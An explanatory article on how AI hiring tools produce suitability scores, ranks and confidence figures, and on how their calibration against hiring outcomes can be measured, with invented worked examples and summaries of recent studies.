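# Confidence scores and calibration of AI recommendations in hiring

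## What a hiring score says and what calibration means

AI hiring tools score applicants based on a CV, a test result or an interview recording. The score may be a match percentage, a star rating, a letter grade or a probability, and employers use it to decide whose application to read first, whom to interview and whom to reject. A tool that gives probabilities is well calibrated if they match how often applicants succeed, so that about 70% of the applicants given a 70% chance of success do succeed. Statisticians apply the same test to weather forecasts. The test is harder to apply in hiring because many scores are not probabilities and because employers see the later work only of the people they hire.

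### Where software attaches numbers

*Resume-ing Control* (Surati, Bellini and Black, 2026) divides recruitment into job design, sourcing, screening, interviewing and offering, often followed by a probation period. Software can score applicants very early in this process. Workday, a large supplier of personnel software, scores most applications in a background process that runs every hour. The software firm CharlieHR compares each CV with the job description and displays a percentage, and the employer chooses which percentage counts as a "fit match" (Tofarides, *Candidate Match Scoring*).

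Most of the scoring happens at the screening stage. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual steps. Software extracts the facts from the CV and the job description, then either converts both into lists of numbers and computes how similar the lists are, or gets an assessment from a large language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT). It then sorts the applicants into a shortlist for a recruiter. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, has asked employers where they use such tools. Its *Key findings* report that employers tend to automate early, before any direct contact with a person, and that they score written applications, behavioural games, psychometric tests and interview transcripts. Many set a cutoff, the minimum score an applicant needs to reach the next stage.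 The ICO's *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026) tells applicants that an employer may reject someone below the cutoff before any recruiter has looked at the application.

At the interview stage, different people may see different numbers about the same applicant. *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments at micro1, a recruitment platform where a language model interviews applicants for 30 to 40 minutes. Every recruiter saw a "Resume Score", which measures how well the keywords in a CV match the position. Some also saw a report on the AI interview, with a rating for each skill and a composite score from 0 to 100. The hiring manager, who held the final interview and passed or failed the applicant, did not see this report.

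A person usually still decides who gets the offer, and suppliers stress this. A Workday spokesperson told ITPro, in *‘The claims in the suit are false’*, that the company's recruiting tools "don't make hiring decisions". But the ICO's *Recruitment rewired*, which draws on evidence from over 30 employers, concludes that many of those that automate are probably relying on solely automated decisions somewhere in the process. The employers volunteered, and the ICO did not audit them. Both statements can be true, because a hiring manager may choose freely among ten finalists after software has removed nine hundred other people. The 22 recruiters whom Surati and colleagues interviewed also believed that they had final authority, although generative AI had helped to define the job, write the interview rubric and summarise what candidates said.

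Employers can also use software after hiring someone. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) lists systems that predict whether a person will stay. Probation also gives the employer its first evidence of whether the earlier scores were right.

### Suitability, rank, probability and confidence

A suitability score rates how well an applicant fits a job, on a scale the supplier chooses. Eightfold (2025), whose platform matches people with jobs, describes its score as a "predicted degree of match" and reports it from 0 to 5 in steps of 0.5. HiredScore, a Workday product, uses letters, with an A for candidates who meet or exceed the basic requirements and a D for those who do not meet them. Workday's help page for the product, *Concept* (2023), adds that a C or D candidate "might still be a great fit". Such grades can be useful, but no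 later event would show that a 3.5 should have been a 3. Nobody can check their calibration until someone ties them to an outcome, which is the later event the score is meant to predict.

A rank is an applicant's place in a list, so it depends on who else applied. The best of forty weak applicants ranks first, and a strong late application moves everyone below it down one place. Suppliers commonly rank applicants by sorting their suitability scores, as Eightfold does.

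A probability needs a named event, such as passing the final interview, meeting a performance standard or staying for a year, so that an employer can count how often it happens. Product descriptions often use the language of probability but leave the event vague. Bullhorn, another recruitment software company, describes a score that ranks candidates by "their likelihood of success in a role" without defining success. Two applicants who sued Eightfold in January 2026 allege that it secretly produces "likelihood of success" scores on a 0-to-5 scale, according to the National Law Review's *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports* (2026). If a score of 4 out of 5 is a likelihood, hiring records could be used to show that it is wrong. Eightfold disputes the allegations, as Jacobs reports in *Lawsuit targets AI hiring systems used by Microsoft and Salesforce*, and uses the term "match" on its own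 page.

A hiring score between 0 and 1 may not be a probability, even if a recruiter reads it as one. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), Bommasani, Bana and colleagues obtained records of 4.2 million applications from pymetrics, a company that had applicants play online games and gave each application a score from 0 to 1. A score above 0.5 became "recommend" and a score below it "do not recommend". Pymetrics trained each model to tell at least 50 current employees in the role from random profiles in its database, so a score of 0.8 is closer to a measure of resemblance to current staff than to an 80% chance of doing the job well. Bommasani and colleagues call the score "probabilistic" in one passage and a percentile, which is a rank, in another.

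A confidence score indicates how certain a system is that its own output is right. The clearest example comes from interviewstream, which sells video-interview software with automatic summaries. Whitehurst (2025), in *Introducing AI Confidence Scores for Deeper Interview Insight*, explains that the score reflects how certain the system is that a point in the summary matches what the candidate said. The score is based on whether the wording overlaps, whether key concepts match, whether the facts are consistent, and whether the summary left anything out. According to interviewstream's training material, reviewers see a percentage for the whole interview and for each question.

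If a candidate for a manager's job says clearly that she has never led a team, and the summary records this accurately, the confidence score should be high even though her suitability for the job may be low. A hurried reader could easily confuse confidence with suitability, and marketing can add to the confusion. One interviewstream page puts its paragraph on summary accuracy under the heading "Accurate AI Candidate Evaluation with Confidence Scoring".

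Recruiters can also mistake uncertainty for a poor match when a product doesn't show the two separately. Workday's skills match displays "Low" or "Unable to Score" when the application or the job posting has too little skills data or is in a language other than English. A recruiter who sees "Low" therefore cannot tell from the label whether the applicant is a poor match or the software lacked usable data.

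### An invented pool of 1,000 applicants

A hypothetical example shows the difference between ranking people well and giving probabilities that match actual outcomes. An employer has 1,000 applicants, of whom 200 would meet its performance standard if hired. Its tool gives each applicant one of five probabilities of meeting that standard.

| Stated probability | Applicants | Successes if the stated figure were right | Applicants who would succeed | Share who would succeed |
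|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 400 | 40 | 20 | 5% |
| 30% | 250 | 75 | 35 | 14% |
| 50% | 180 | 90 | 45 | 25% |
| 70% | 110 | 77 | 55 | 50% |
| 90% | 60 | 54 | 45 | 75% |
| All | 1,000 | 336 | 200 | 20% |

No real employer could fill in the last two columns. If it hired only the 60 people in the 90% group, it would see 45 successes and 15 failures but learn nothing about the 155 rejected applicants who would also have met the standard. Statisticians call this problem selective labels, because the hiring decision determines whose outcomes the employer observes.

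The base rate is the share of applicants in a pool who would succeed on the chosen outcome:

base rate = successes ÷ applicants = 200 ÷ 1,000 = 20%

It is specific to this applicant pool and this standard. It would fall if the standard were stricter or if an advertisement drew in many unqualified people.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. For every probability *p* that the tool gives out,

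share of successes among applicants given *p* = *p*

The invented tool is miscalibrated in all five groups, and its scores are too high in each. A manager who hires ten people from the 70% group expects seven good employees but gets five on average. Across the whole pool, the scores imply 336 successes, but there are 200. Chance can cause small gaps, so measuring calibration takes some care, but if the true success rate were 70%, the observed rate in a group of 110 would seldom differ from it by more than about nine points.

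Discrimination, in the statistical sense, is how well the scores separate applicants who succeed from those who do not. (Unlawful discrimination is a different matter.) One simple measure is a difference between two averages:

mean score of successes − mean score of failures = 57% − 28% = 29 points

This measure changes if somebody stretches or squeezes the scale. The AUC, short for "area under the curve" after the graph from which statisticians derive it, depends only on the order. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half:

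AUC = (pairs where the success scores higher + ½ × tied pairs) ÷ all pairs

The pool contains 200 × 800 = 160,000 such pairs. The success scores higher in 115,550 of them and the two tie in 24,900, so counting each tie as half, the AUC is (115,550 + 12,450) ÷ 160,000 = 0.80. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. For comparison, Aka and colleagues used conventional information such as the CV to predict which junior candidates would pass the final interview, with an AUC of 0.62. Adding the AI interview report raised it to 0.79. The study did not observe how people later performed in the job, and an AUC for one outcome does not carry over to another.

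The invented tool ranks candidates fairly well but is badly calibrated. Replacing its five labels with 5%, 14%, 25%, 50% and 75% would make its calibration perfect but leave the AUC at exactly 0.80, because the candidates' order would stay the same. Replacing them with 91%, 92%, 93%, 94% and 95% would also leave the AUC at 0.80, even though those numbers would be absurd as probabilities. A high AUC is therefore no evidence that a score of 70% corresponds to a 70% probability.

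Calibration alone also doesn't show that a tool is useful. If 20% of applicants would succeed in the job, a tool that gave every applicant a score of 20% would be perfectly calibrated. But its AUC would be 0.5, and the employer could do as well by choosing at random.

Which property matters more depends on how the employer uses the score. An employer filling 60 interview slots from the top of a list needs only the order. An employer that rejects everyone whose stated chance of doing well is below 50%, or tells a hiring manager that a candidate's chance is 70%, also relies on the value of the score.

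### Why errors are costly

An employer that hires the wrong person will probably find out during probation, but it seldom learns that it has rejected the right one. In the invented pool, a cutoff of 50% turns away 650 people, 55 of whom would have met the standard, and the employer cannot tell those 55 from the other 595. Applicants cannot easily point out the mistake either. According to Jacobs, critics of automated scoring object that applicants cannot see their detailed rankings or the data behind them.

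One tool may also serve many employers. The pymetrics records cover 156 employers from December 2018 to December 2022. Positions drew 2,404 applications on average, and the models did not recommend 41.8% of applications. Bommasani and colleagues treat not being recommended as equivalent to rejection, since no staff could read so many applications by hand. They found 42 models in use at more than one company, although very few applicants were assessed by the same model at two employers. More often, different models assessed the same game results, which pymetrics stored and reused for 330 days, so a bad session could affect an applicant's other applications during that time.

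Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation. If the four decisions were independent and each had the average rejection rate, the figure would be about 3%, though this is a rough estimate because positions differ. Among those who applied to ten, 4% got none, and at every number of applications the rate was higher than Bommasani and colleagues calculated for independent decisions. The repeated rejections may not be mistakes, because some people may suit few of the jobs they apply for, and the study did not test whether the games predict performance. Bommasani and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which Kline and colleagues sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies, and rejections across firms looked independent. That comparison is weaker than it seems because Kline's team designed its applicants to be about equally appealing, unlike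 real applicants.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) disputes the idea that a shared algorithm shuts the same people out everywhere. If firms all use one ranking and hire in turn, each taking the best candidate still available, someone rejected by the first firm may still be hired by a later one, because the top candidates are already taken. This argument depends on firms hiring by rank. If every firm instead requires a score of at least 0.5, an applicant who scores 0.4 is rejected by all of them, however many rivals find jobs elsewhere.

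Applying more widely helps. Bommasani and colleagues had pymetrics run a random sample of applicants through 495 of its models, and every applicant got recommendations from at least 52. But when they simulated a realistic spread of applications, an applicant needed 25 applications to bring the risk of rejection by every model below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models' decisions had been independent.

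## How the scores and confidence figures are produced

The meaning of a 70% score depends on how the hiring tool produced it. Some tools estimate how often similar applicants succeeded in the past. Others measure how closely a CV resembles a job description, or have a language model generate a number. A product may combine several methods and display only the final score, so an employer has to ask the supplier how the product produces the score before it can judge whether the score is right.

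### Classifiers trained on past decisions

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort new cases. For hiring, a developer collects past applications, labels each one a success or a failure, and reduces each to features, which are measurable facts such as years of relevant work. Training then finds a weight for every feature. In logistic regression, the simplest common type, the program adds up the weighted features and converts the total into a probability:

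log-odds = starting value + (weight × feature) for each feature

probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−log-odds))

The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio, so log-odds of 0 correspond to 50%. Suppose the invented employer's tool starts at −2.8 and adds 0.25 for each year of relevant experience and 0.3 for each required skill. An applicant with five years and eight skills gets −2.8 + 1.25 + 2.4 = 0.85, which converts to 70%. A sixth year would raise her to 75%. The same extra year would raise an applicant at 10% to only about 12%, because a fixed step in log-odds changes the probability less near the ends of the scale. More elaborate classifiers replace the weighted sum with a more flexible function, but many still convert log-odds to a probability in the same way.

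The output is an estimated probability of the event recorded in the labels. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) describes Match Score, a model that Eightfold trained on hiring data. In testing it, the researchers counted a candidate as successful if, for example, the employer had held an on-site interview, sent an offer or hired the person. Recruiters and managers make those decisions, so a classifier trained on such labels predicts what they would decide. If they used to pass over good candidates with career breaks, the classifier will give such candidates low probabilities and look accurate when tested on the old records.

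The starting value is a less obvious source of error, because it builds the base rate of the training data into every prediction. Suppose the invented tool learned from an earlier pool in which 40% of applicants succeeded, while only 20% of the present pool would. The overall odds of success have then fallen from 0.4 ÷ 0.6 = 0.67 to 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25. If nothing else has changed, the odds behind every stated figure are about 2.7 times too high. Correcting for this changes the tool's 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% to 4%, 14%, 27%, 47% and 77%. The true rates in the invented pool are 5%, 14%, 25%, 50% and 75%, so a change of applicant pool could account for almost all of the tool's overstatement.

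Sometimes the developer chooses the mix of training examples. When pymetrics trained its models to distinguish current employees from random profiles, it chose the proportion of each, which did not necessarily reflect the share of applicants who would do well.

### Text similarity

Software that compares a CV with a job description needs no record of past outcomes. It converts each document into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and computes the cosine of the angle between the two:

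cosine = sum of the products of matching entries ÷ (length of first vector × length of second vector)

In the simplest version, the vectors' entries are word counts. If a job description mentions payroll three times, tax twice and audit once, and a CV mentions payroll once, tax twice and audit twice, the products add up to 3 + 4 + 2 = 9. The vectors' lengths are √14 and √9, or 3.74 and 3, so the cosine is 9 ÷ 11.2 = 0.80.

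The 0.80 means that the two documents use these words in fairly similar proportions. It is not an 80% probability, because the calculation does not refer to any later event. A CV whose only relevant line is "I have no experience of payroll, tax or audit" mentions each word once and gets a cosine of 0.93. An applicant who pastes the job description into her CV gets close to 1.

Newer products usually replace word counts with embeddings, which are vectors from a neural network that places texts with similar meanings near each other. An embedding can match "wages administration" with "payroll", and it may handle the applicant who denies all experience better. The score still measures resemblance, and its scale depends on the embedding model. One model may give 0.8 to almost any two business documents, while another gives it only to near-copies. An employer could find out what 0.8 means by checking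 what share of past applicants with roughly that score went on to succeed. That share might be 5% or 50%, and it would apply only to that software and a similar applicant pool.

### Ranking models and star ratings

A ranking model learns to put applicants in order. The developer supplies pairs of people who applied for the same job, marks which of the two did better, and adjusts the model until the better one usually gets the higher score. A common version uses this formula:

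chance that A belongs above B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

If A scores 4.1 and B scores 3.0, the difference of 1.1 gives a 75% chance that A is the better of the two. Scores of 104.1 and 103.0 would give the same 75%. This kind of training determines only the differences between scores, so their level can't be used to judge whether either person could do the job.

A supplier produces stars by dividing the range of scores into bands. If the top tenth of each pool gets five stars, even a weak pool will have five-star candidates. Fixed cut points avoid this, but the stars are then only as meaningful as the scores they are based on. Bands also hide differences between candidates. If the invented employer gave five stars to everyone in its top two groups, 170 people would have them and 100 of those would succeed, which is 59%. A recruiter could no longer see that 60 of the 170 have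 a 75% chance of succeeding and the other 110 have a 50% chance.

Anzenberg and colleagues describe Match Score's output as a "calibrated score from 1–5". They measure its accuracy with the AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve, and a combined measure that treats everyone at or above the median score as selected. All three depend only on the order of the applicants, so they cannot confirm that the scores are calibrated.

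### Scores that a language model writes on request

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To get a score, a developer puts the CV and the job description into a prompt and asks for a number. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues, 2026) examined such scores at Malt, a European marketplace for freelancers. The researchers created 10,800 artificial freelancer profiles and 16 project descriptions, and paired every profile with every project. For each of the 172,800 pairs, they asked Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model used on the marketplace, for the probability of hiring on a ten-point scale, where 2.5 meant 25%.

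The scores ran from 3 to 9 and centred on 6.5. They are ratings of fit, not probabilities of being hired, whatever the prompt calls them. If they were probabilities, a client choosing among these candidates would hire about 65% of them, but a client with one project normally hires one person. Hoffmann and colleagues point out that they designed every profile to be at least minimally relevant, which explains the lack of very low scores but doesn't make a score of 6.5 equivalent to a 65% chance.

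A weighted sum of the profile's attributes accounted for 90% of the variation in the scores, so the model behaved much like the logistic regression above. But its weights came from its general training, which included no instruction about how Malt's freelancers had performed, whereas a classifier learns its weights from labelled outcomes. The wording of the request may also affect the scores. Hoffmann and colleagues warn that asking for a hiring probability instead of a quality score could lead the model to factor in considerations such as the freelancer's likelihood of accepting the project.

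Anzenberg and colleagues also had language models rate candidates. Their prompt listed six criteria, including relevant experience, skills and seniority, and asked for step-by-step reasoning. They split each model's scores at that model's median and treated candidates in the upper part as selected. This makes models with different scales comparable, but it discards any information the scores might have contained about an applicant's chances.

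### Getting a confidence figure from a language model

Developers can estimate how far to trust a language model's answer in several ways, and the results can differ. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) note in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that a model's token probabilities can be well calibrated while the confidence it states in words is not, or the reverse.

Some confidence scores come from token probabilities, which the model produces as it writes. Before each token, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If the prompt asks whether an applicant meets a requirement and the model puts 0.8 on "yes" and 0.2 on "no", the developer can record 0.8 as the confidence score. In a variant called P(True), the model first answers, then judges whether its answer is true, and the developer uses the probability of the token "True". For a longer answer,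 the developer multiplies the probabilities of all its tokens and usually corrects for length, since every extra token makes the product smaller.

The same method works on a written confidence figure. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) has the model begin a decimal with "0." and reads the probability of each digit that could follow. It then takes a weighted average, with each digit standing for the middle of its range:

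confidence = sum over the digits 0 to 9 of [probability of digit × (digit ÷ 10 + 0.05)]

If the model assigns a probability of 0.1 to the digit 6, 0.6 to 7 and 0.3 to 8, the result is (0.1 × 0.65) + (0.6 × 0.75) + (0.3 × 0.85) = 0.77. Reading only the model's written answer would have given about 0.7 and missed that 8 was more probable than 6.

Token probabilities measure how strongly a model favours certain words after a given text, and they depend heavily on that text. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took answers from five open models on four sets of questions and changed only the text before each answer. The average token probability was 15% after a bare question and 73% after the prompt that had originally asked for an answer and a confidence. The ranking of the answers by probability also changed, so simple rescaling cannot explain the shift. Many commercial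 suppliers also withhold token probabilities, which leaves their customers with the other two methods.

Stated confidence is the easiest to get because the developer only has to ask for it, but the reply depends on how the developer asks. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, tested three prompts on five small models from the Qwen2.5 family. One prompt asked for a number from 0 to 100, another asked for one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and the third let the model answer or pass, with one point for a right answer and a loss of two for a wrong one. If the prompts had measured the same thing, they would have ranked the questions in the same order, but the rank correlations between them were only 0.13, −0.07 and 0.25, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation.

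Most of the numerical replies were also very high, with 13,121 of 15,000 at 90 or above. Under the points system, answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right exceeds two thirds, so a model that is 90% confident should always answer, but it declined to answer in 27% of these cases. If an employer's supplier rewrites the prompt, a confidence figure of 85% may therefore mean something different from what it meant the month before.

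A developer measures agreement by running the same prompt many times with some randomness switched on and counting how often the most common answer appears. If 45 of 50 runs recommend an interview, the agreement is 90%. That figure measures how consistent the model's answers are. It is also the probability that the recommendation is right only if recommendations with 90% agreement happen to be right 90% of the time.

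### Which figure is best calibrated

Earlier studies disagreed. According to Kim and Kang, Tian and colleagues found in 2023 that stated confidence was better calibrated than probabilities from the model's sampling, while Ni and colleagues found in 2024 that token probabilities did better on less common questions. Work from 2026 on newer models explains much of the disagreement but doesn't settle which method is better.

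The strongest models can be quite good at stating their confidence. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models for an answer and a probability on each of 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. It used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, counting 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Lower is better, and guessing at random among four options while stating 25% scores 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about level with a human volunteer at 0.105. Five models did worse than random guessing, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's more recent releases, scored 0.367.

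The same models can look different on other tasks. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) asked flagship models to read values off charts. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models from 2024 and 2025 to predict a person's age at death from sex and current age, and to state the chance that the prediction was within a given number of years. They compared the answers with official US life tables. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 open mathematical conjectures that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling.

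| Task | Model | Average stated confidence | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Reading charts | GPT-5.6 Sol | 98% | 97% |
| Reading charts | Fable 5 | 89% | 97% |
| Reading charts | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | 84% |
| Predicting age at death | Five reasoning models | 54% | 54% |
| Predicting age at death | Six other chat models | 67% | 53% |
| Settling open conjectures | ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra | 62% | 10% |

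Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the best-calibrated models on ConfidenceBench but was overconfident by 14 points on charts, so good calibration on one task is weak evidence of good calibration on another. Difficulty explains part of this variation. Across all their tests, Michael and colleagues found that confidence averaged 88% and accuracy 79%. Overconfidence was worst on hard material such as logic puzzles, and there was some underconfidence on easy science questions. Sánchez found that accuracy fell when the relevant documents were mixed with irrelevant ones, and reports that the models' stated confidence was the same for right and wrong answers. The study has a single author, who works at a company, and his own audit found that several of its conclusions depend on how the answers were graded.

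The large gap on the conjectures also arose because the model chose the problems it rated highest, and many of the highest estimates will be too high. The same thing happens with a shortlist. Some applicants reach the top partly because the tool overrated them, so even a tool whose errors average out to zero across the pool will tend to overrate the people an employer interviews.

Smaller models are worse at stating their confidence. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-trained models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) compared stated confidence with token probabilities on the same answers and found stated confidence worse calibrated in every model it tested. But such comparisons are fragile. When Kim and Kang changed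 the text before the answer, the better-calibrated method switched in 8 of their 20 combinations of model and question set.

Agreement across runs was the most useful signal overall in the small Qwen models that Ghosh and colleagues tested, although its average gap between confidence and accuracy was 7 points, against 4 for the stated figures once calibrated. The stated figures had a smaller gap because they stayed close to the base rate of 28% and rarely went above 50%. They therefore did little to separate right answers from wrong ones, much like the tool in the first section that gives every applicant 20%. Agreement separated right answers from wrong ones about twice as well and had the better Brier score.

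In stronger models, agreement across runs tends to reach its maximum. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers that 53 people had collected by running each question 50 times. On hard graduate-level multiple-choice questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of runs for 77% of the results. The answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. A smaller check on Claude models found a similar pattern, with Claude Opus 4.7 wrong on 36% of its high-agreement questions and the less consistent Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrong on 20%. Ding also compared agreement, stated confidence and P(True) on 50 questions. Agreement tracked correctness slightly better and stated confidence was better for deciding which questions to skip, but all the differences were within the margin of error.

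Calibration rankings of models need the same caution. If two models always give 100% confidence, and one is right on 90% of questions and the other on 70%, the first is off by 10 points and the second by 30, although both assign confidence in the same way. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, corrected for accuracy in such comparisons and found that the model that had looked better calibrated often no longer did. A supplier that advertises a switch to a better-calibrated model may only have switched to a more accurate one, which is still an improvement but doesn't make the confidence figure more informative.

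Buyers are unlikely to find calibration figures in the model developers' own documents. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked at the technical reports or model cards of nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and none reported calibration. They also argue that the later stages of training make calibration worse. Base models are reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but training on human ratings makes them less so, even as accuracy rises. Most benchmarks also reward confident guessing, because "I don't know" gets the same zero as a wrong answer.

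All of this evidence concerns questions with known answers or known frequencies. The age-at-death test is the closest to hiring, since nobody can say when a particular person will die, and the reasoning models did well on it. But life tables are public, and a model may have learned them in training. No public table gives the share of accountants with six years' experience who meet one company's performance standard. Even with this possible advantage, the models did poorly on the hardest version of the task. Their average estimate of the chance of guessing the age to within one year was 34%, but the true figure was 10%.

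### Rescoring altered copies of an application

Repeating an identical prompt shows only the randomness inside the program. An ordinary classifier has none and returns the same score for the same application every time. Even in a language model, repetition can miss how much the answer depends on the order of the options. When Ding shuffled that order in his study, GPT-4.1 kept choosing the same content on only 56% of questions, although its confidence had appeared very high with the order fixed.

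Perturbation tests this sensitivity by making small changes to the input and scoring it again. Suppose the invented employer's tool reports finer scores than its five labels, and its cutoff is 50%. An applicant's CV scores 51%. The employer makes five copies, hides a different detail in each, and gets scores of 47%, 52%, 49%, 55% and 51%. The mean is 50.8%, but two of the five copies fall below the cutoff, so whether she goes through depends on details as small as the ones the employer hid. If the copies had scored between 68% and 72%, the same changes would not have affected whether she went through.

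Nair, Vejsbjerg and colleagues (2025), in *Humble AI in the real-world*, applied this idea to whole rankings. The researchers, from IBM, the recruitment software company Workable and Lancaster University, worked with real job specifications and anonymised candidate profiles from a widely used hiring platform. "Humble AI" is an earlier proposal, by Knowles and colleagues, that developers should build systems around the possibility of being wrong. The method needs no access to the inside of the scoring tool:

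1. Make altered copies of each candidate's profile by masking features at random.
2. Score every copy, so that each candidate has a spread of scores in place of one.
3. Draw one score at random from each candidate's spread and rank all the candidates on the drawn scores.
4. Repeat the draw many times and count how often each candidate lands in each position.

The counts give every candidate a rank set, which is a list of possible positions with a probability for each. The researchers summarise it with the expected rank and the rank entropy:

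expected rank = sum over positions of (probability of position × position)

rank entropy = −(sum over positions of [probability × log of probability])

(The paper prints the second formula without the minus sign.) A candidate who comes 10th in every simulation has an expected rank of 10 and an entropy of 0. A candidate who comes 1st half the time and 19th the other half also has an expected rank of 10, but an entropy of 0.69 with natural logarithms. Entropy ignores how far apart the ranks are, so a candidate who alternates between 9th and 11th also has an entropy of 0.69. This is a good reason to look at the variance of the ranks too, as the researchers did.

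The test covered 16 job postings and assumed 1,000 candidates for each job and a recruiter who would look at 50. It compared the ordinary list, based on one score per candidate, with the list based on expected rank. Their overlap was measured by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of names on both lists divided by the number on at least one, and it ranged from 0.00 to 0.70. The highest value, for a pharmaceutical warehouse associate, means that the two lists of 50 shared about 41 names. In the other 15 postings the lists shared fewer than half their names, and typically about 13. They had one name in common for a sales executive and none for a business development manager. For two data engineer postings, the lists shared 15 names in one case and 4 in the other.

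Nair and colleagues conclude that most candidates are indistinguishable after allowing for uncertainty, and that ranking them strictly by single scores can be arbitrary. The average entropies, from 2.7 to 3.7, support this conclusion. If the logarithms are natural, these values represent as much uncertainty as an even spread over roughly 14 to 41 positions. This is a serious concern for an employer that interviews only the top few candidates.

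The low overlap does not show that the second list is better, though. A masked profile lacks information that the real one contains, so the expected rank partly measures how a candidate would fare if everybody's profile had gaps. It may favour people who mention the same strength several times over people who mention a decisive qualification once. The amount of masking also affects the result, since hiding more features normally spreads the scores more widely.

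The researchers tested whether averaging helps when the true ranking is known. They created an artificial ranking, added random noise to the scores, and tried to recover the ranking over 30 trials. The expected rank came much closer to the true ranking than single scores did. But they had drawn the noise symmetrically around each true value, and averaging cancels that kind of error. It would not cancel an error that lowers the same candidate's score every time. They had no such check for real candidates, and they acknowledge that the true outcome of a screening decision is unknown.

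In the prototype, a recruiter can switch from the ordinary list to one based on expected rank. A second table shows candidates with high entropy, who may need a manual review, and the recruiter can choose how many to see. The team presented the prototype at a half-day workshop with 30 recruiters, personnel specialists and policy makers. Participants were receptive to the main idea, but one objected that a recruiter might mistake the software's uncertainty about candidates in the separate table for a fault in the candidates themselves. The researchers are considering merging the two lists. Participants also said that recruiters have little time for detailed reviews, and that they infer things from a CV that automated parsers probably miss. The workshop did not measure whether the prototype improved anyone's decisions.

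### Stable scores can be wrong

If the tool scored a hundred more copies for the applicant whose five copies averaged 50.8%, the average would settle, perhaps at 51%, and the employer could be quite sure that the tool gives that applicant 51%. But in the invented pool, only a quarter of the people with a stated chance of 50% would meet the standard, so the more precise figure would still be about twice as high as it should be.

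Repeatability is easy to demonstrate, and a supplier may offer it as evidence of reliability. Hoffmann and colleagues scored every pair three times, and the scores varied for only 2.5% of the pairs, never by more than one point. Repeatability matters because an applicant's result should not depend on when the software ran. But a repeatable model that undervalues some kind of experience will do so on nearly every run. Masking has the same limit. If the tool penalises a career break in every copy of a CV, the scores will be close together and the entropy will be low, even though the tool consistently misjudges the applicant.

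Language models do repeat their mistakes in this way. For 28% of the questions that Ding's participants put to GPT-4.1, every person who ran the question got a confident wrong answer, even though they had written their own prompts. A second model from another company is a weaker check than it seems. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 questions and picked the same wrong option on 10 of them, about twice as often as Ding would expect from chance and each model's answering patterns. Ding had an answer key to compare with, although it may have been wrong for some of those questions. An employer has to create its own key by deciding what counts as success and finding out which applicants achieve it.

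## Choosing the outcome and observing it for rejected applicants

Calibration refers to a particular outcome, and an applicant's probability differs from one outcome to another. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) covers 88,666 applications to a large US company for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. About 5.4% of the applications led to an interview, 1.1% to an offer and 0.6% to a hire. A tool that gave every applicant 5.4% would be perfectly calibrated for interviews, but its scores would be nine times too high for hires. Choosing an outcome is easier than finding out how rejected applicants would have done on it.

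### Five outcomes compared

The delays in this table are typical ones and vary between employers.

| Outcome | When the employer knows it | Main sources of noise | Whose judgement it reflects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview invitation | Days or weeks | Hurried reading, differences between recruiters | The recruiter's |
| Offer | Weeks or months | Short interviews, differences between interviewers | The interviewers' |
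| Supervisor rating | Six months to a year | Differences between supervisors, coarse scales | The supervisor's |
| Measured output | Months | Differences in tasks, teams and equipment | That of whoever chose the measure |
| Retention | At the end of the chosen period, often a year | Pay, rival offers, family events | The employee's, or the manager's after a dismissal |

Interview invitations provide the most data, since every applicant either gets one or doesn't, but they may reflect very little thought. Li and colleagues cite a study of hiring for software jobs in which recruiters spent a median of 31 seconds on each CV. Researchers, including Sood in *RecruitBench*, use the outcome anyway because it is available. Sood does not claim that the employers' interview decisions were right.

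Offers draw on more evidence. At the company that Li and colleagues studied, interviewers graded each candidate on technical skills, communication and cultural fit, and then voted, but none had seen the candidate do the job. A hire also depends on whether the candidate accepts the offer, so a model that predicts hires partly predicts who has better options elsewhere.

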